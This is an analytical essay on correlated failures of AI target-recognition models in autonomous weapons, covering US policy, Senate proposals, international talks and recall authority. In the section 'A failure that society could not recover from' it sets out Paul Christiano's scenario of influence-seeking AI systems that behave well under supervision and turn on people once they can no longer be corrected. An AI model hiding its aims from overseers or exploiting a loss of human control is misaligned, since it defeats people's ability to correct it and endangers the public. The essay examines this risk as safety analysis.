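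In March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it. At a hearing in May, two judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, could justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

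The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about the designations. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk.

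On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to it. The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. By September, it had moved 90% of its classified AI work to other models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

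The rulings concern the government's powers and motives, not whether any model is reliable enough to choose targets. The replacement of Claude also shows that one company's refusal can prevent little when the buyer has other suppliers. If the new models go into many military systems, those systems will share the models' flaws. Using several suppliers might reduce that risk somewhat.

### A failure that society could not recover from

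The AI researcher Paul Christiano extended the worry about joint failure beyond weapons in a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*. Christiano imagines a society that gradually hands much of its economy, infrastructure and defence to automated systems, until it can no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure".

In this account, the failure begins with a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few systems meet conditions unlike those in their training and fail. Their failures disrupt the systems around them, which then face unfamiliar conditions too. The damage spreads, and frightened people make further mistakes.

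This part of the account could describe innocent error, but Christiano is mainly concerned with systems that pursue influence for their own ends. Training rewards behaviour that looks good to people. A system that seeks influence has a reason to behave well while people can correct or replace it, and loses that reason once they can't.

Using different models offers some protection against innocent errors. But systems that seek influence could still turn against people at the same time, even if they had different weights and different flaws, because they would all be responding to the same loss of human control.

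A long safe record is also less reassuring in Christiano's case than in cases of innocent error. If a trustworthy system and an influence-seeking one would both behave perfectly under supervision, perfect behaviour doesn't help tell them apart. With innocent error, the record is at least evidence of how the system behaves in conditions it has already met.

One objection is that training may not produce systems that hide their aims and wait for a better moment to act. The CoinRun experiments showed that an agent can learn the wrong aim, but that agent went the wrong way as soon as the researchers moved the coin. Real systems might also reveal their aims too early, which would warn people. The warning would help only if developers looked for the cause, because removing only the systems that misbehaved openly would leave the ones that hid their aims.

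Another objection is that systems that seek influence have no obvious reason to cooperate. Rivals might expose each other or try to keep human institutions working. But Christiano's scenario doesn't depend on a conspiracy, since many systems could do enough damage by separately ignoring instructions during a crisis.

The claim about recovery can be true even if no system has hidden aims. Suppose a port has 200 automated cranes and enough trained staff to operate 40 by hand. If ten cranes fail separately, the staff can operate all ten by hand. If a shared flaw stops all 200, the port can still work at a fifth of its capacity until engineers repair the software. If the port has dismissed its crane operators, the same flaw stops it completely. Recovery becomes much harder if the engineers also depend on the failed model for power, communications or writing code.

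Past failures give some reason for optimism. Within ten days of CrowdStrike's faulty update, the number of computers in contact with its service was almost back to normal. People still knew how to repair the machines, and the machines did not resist. Christiano warns of a future in which one or both of those conditions no longer hold.

### When each conclusion follows

Scharre's case for human approval depends on whether a shared flaw can cause many wrong strikes before anyone can intervene. It also requires either that such a disaster be much worse than the same number of scattered mistakes, or that there be too little evidence to show that such disasters are acceptably rare. Finally, operators must reject enough of the wrong targets they see. If they accept 95% of them, their approval prevents only one wrong strike in twenty, unless one of them can halt the whole fleet.

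Arkin's case for machines holds only if their advantage in ordinary use outweighs the harm from their rare disasters. This is most plausible for a weapon such as a ship's missile defence, which works in a limited area, attacks objects that are easy to recognise and has a crew nearby to switch it off. It is much less plausible for drones that search for hours among civilians after losing contact with their operators. Speed is a further reason to delegate only where waiting for approval would cause more deaths than it would prevent by catching mistakes.

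Christiano's conclusion follows for innocent errors if a shared failure can stop the services people need to repair it. Society can guard against this by keeping trained staff, manual controls and some equipment that doesn't depend on the same models. Those precautions may not be enough if the systems also pursue their own aims, because the systems could behave well until people had abandoned the precautions.

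## What weapons rules require

The danger of letting weapons choose their own targets depends partly on how many of them could fail before anyone stopped them. The main public rules on autonomous weapons don't explicitly require armies to estimate that number. They mostly require reviews of one type of weapon at a time, without specifying how many copies will be in use.

### The Pentagon's directive

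The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version written by Scharre's team. It covers weapons that select their own targets and *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each target.

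The directive requires testing to show that a weapon works "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Testing must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", the closest the directive comes to addressing joint failure. That phrase could cover a swarm whose drones confuse each other. It fits less well if 50 drones all mistake the same kind of lorry for a missile launcher, because each drone is doing what it would do alone. The directive sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials, although it puts a senior official in charge of work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

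Developers must also "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The definition of failure is broad and includes decoys, jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". To minimise here means to reduce the risk of wrong strikes to an acceptable level while still completing the mission. The directive doesn't specify how to measure "consequences", so reviewers could consider either the damage from a single weapon or the total damage from a flaw that every copy shares, which Scharre wants armies to calculate.

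The directive also relies on a general safety standard, Military Standard 882E, which rates how often an accident is likely, both for a single item and across a whole fleet. The fleet rating measures frequency, so it doesn't distinguish 300 accidents in one day from 300 spread over a year.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". These rules limit how long one weapon can go wrong, but many weapons can still go wrong at once. If they all request operator input, the requests can form a queue like the one that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco. The directive sets no minimum number of operators, so a developer who expects many simultaneous requests would do better to make the drones break off the attack.

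Some autonomous weapons also need senior approval. Three top officials must agree before formal development, and three must agree again before the weapon is put into operational use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt, despite the two fatal accidents in 2003, and so would a drone that steers itself to a target its operator has picked. Both would still need testing and a legal review.

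In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The directive's separate testing rules still apply, but the senior reviewers no longer check that the testing was good enough. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to report such waivers to Congress, with the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the original approval. The number of units is not on this list, so an approval granted when the Army planned to buy 50 drones would seem to cover 5,000. The list also doesn't mention other weapons that use the same model. Officials could therefore approve a drone and a robot boat separately without considering that both rely on the same target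 recogniser.

It is also unclear whether retraining a model on new data makes its algorithms "substantially" different. Changes that don't need a new review still need enough testing to show that "critical safety features have not been degraded". This is hard to show for a learned model, because retraining invalidates much of the evidence from earlier tests. The directive also requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly. In a war, commanders will want a retrained model within days, which leaves little time for retesting.

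The most useful provision for a fleet may be the requirement to monitor changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. This nearly describes distribution shift. A team that received data from every unit could notice a shift before any single crew did. The directive lets the military decide how to organise the monitoring.

### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in national security. No updated text appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it, so outsiders can't tell whether anything has changed.

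The memorandum could make joint failures more or less likely. It calls for "diverse suppliers" and criticises dependence on single vendors, so fewer weapons might share a model. The worry seems to be that a supplier could cut off access, as in the dispute with Anthropic, rather than that one supplier's products could all make the same mistake. The memorandum also directs agencies to share AI tools across "multiple missions where possible", which would spread the same model more widely.

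The memorandum's definition of robustness would improve the directive. A robust system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers who applied this definition would have to try a target recogniser in snow even if the Army planned to use it only in the desert, but the definition sets no minimum performance for such conditions. The memorandum also ordered standard test methods within 120 days, but it allows officials to withhold them from the public.

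Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need updating because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The disagreement matters because the definitions determine which weapons need senior approval.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Defense Secretary Hegseth a letter with six questions (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including strikes that people carry out on an AI system's recommendation. He also asked how the Pentagon would offset the risks if the revision shortened testing or sped up fielding.

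The letter raises the possibility that an enemy could make hastily fielded weapons cause accidents so that host countries would restrict US bases and flights. An enemy with that aim would have good reason to look for a flaw shared by a whole fleet. None of the six questions is about shared flaws, though an answer to the question on enemy manipulation might have to address them.

### The Senate's proposals

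In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write much of the directive into law. According to Liang, the bill would also require weapons to have a way for people to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record would be the most useful change for detecting joint failure, because it would bring together incidents that the units involved see as unrelated.

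The bill would give the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would order a study of whether AI is eroding soldiers' essential skills, which an army will need if it finds a shared flaw and has to switch its machines off.

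Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision makes clearer who is accountable for a strike, but a commander can be fully responsible for 200 wrong strikes without having had any way to stop them.

The House of Representatives passed its version on 22 July. The House committee's text would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating its directive, but it was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, but its announcement doesn't list which of the Senate's provisions survived. None of these proposals is law until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

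### International law

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review new weapons and determine whether using them would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews anyway, including for modified weapons.

Each state carries out its own reviews and doesn't have to publish them. A reviewer could ask what would happen if a thousand copies misidentified the same kind of vehicle, but Article 36 doesn't require it. Weapons that usually hit the right target but occasionally all hit the wrong one might still be legal, even if the reviewer knew about the shared flaw, because the law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a military target.

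The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended stricter rules in 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. For the rest, it recommends limits on their targets and on the duration, area and scale of their use. A limit on scale would address joint failure more directly than anything in the US directive, because it could cap how many copies operate at once.

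The scope of the proposed ban depends on what a commander must be able to predict. A commander could predict that the fleet of 1,000 units described earlier will average four failures a day over the long run, but not whether tomorrow's attack will bring one failure or 300. The fleet would therefore count as unpredictable only if the rule requires commanders to predict the outcome of individual attacks. The Red Cross position isn't binding, so states would have to settle this question in a treaty.

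They are a long way from doing so. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one.

At the November 2026 review conference, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened over the final days. Russia objected to "negotiate", which became "elaborate". "Protocol" became "instrument", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. Løvold favours a treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition.

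An expert group will continue drafting rules on autonomous weapons until 2028 and recommend whether they should be binding, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

### What it would take to recall a weapon

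Civilian vehicle rules already deal with shared flaws. US carmakers must report a safety defect to an outside regulator within five working days of identifying it, and recalls like Waymo's cover every car that runs the flawed software.

After an Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed eight people, the US military grounded every Osprey for about three months. Doing the same with weapons that run a learned model would be harder, because a drone hitting the wrong lorry may be less obvious than an aircraft crash.

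Pooling incident reports would help, because a shared flaw may be noticeable only in the combined total. Suppose ten battalions use the same drone, each normally averages one known wrong strike a month, and a shared flaw doubles that rate. A battalion that sees two wrong strikes has little reason to worry, since two or more occur by chance in 26% of normal months. But 20 or more across all ten battalions would occur by chance in only about one month in 290, if ordinary mistakes are independent.

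Each report would also need to record the exact software version, so that investigators could see whether the failures began with one update and find every other unit running that update. The Senate's proposed record of a weapon's "logic" may be of limited use for a learned model, which has no list of rules to inspect. A copy of the weights and the sensor data would be more useful, because engineers could rerun the model on the same scene and try to reproduce the mistake.

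Such records should also list the models inside each weapon, so that investigators who find a flaw in a drone know to check the robot boat that uses the same recogniser. The Senate bill might help, because it would require contractors that use AI to submit a machine-readable "AI bill of materials" and update it within 48 hours, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. How much it would help depends on whether the list would have to name base models and training data.

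Somebody must then have the authority to stop every copy. Directive 3000.09 requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" weapons that show unintended behaviour, but it doesn't designate an official who must ground a whole type or specify how many incidents should trigger that decision. The manufacturer may not be able to act alone. Under NSPM-11, no company may have the power to disable a military AI system, or to modify it significantly without the government's approval. This prevents a supplier from switching off an army's weapons in a dispute, but a supplier that discovers a dangerous flaw must persuade officials to act, whereas Waymo could restrict its own cars the same day.

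One candidate for this authority is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon wants in initial operation by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its mission includes building up cheap unmanned weapons quickly. A commander with that mission would have a reason to keep a doubtful weapon in service. According to PolicyRisk, the Senate bill allowed for a similar command and would have made its commander the main authority for testing such weapons. In California, by contrast, the agency that barred Waymo from freeways had no stake in how many rides the company sold.

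Grounding a type of drone during a war could lead to deaths if soldiers depend on it, so the official in charge would also need to be able to issue a narrower order. If the drones misidentified vehicles in snow, for example, the order could bar their use in snow until engineers had retrained the model. The order might not reach a drone that had lost its radio link, and a time limit set before launch may then be the only way to end its attack.
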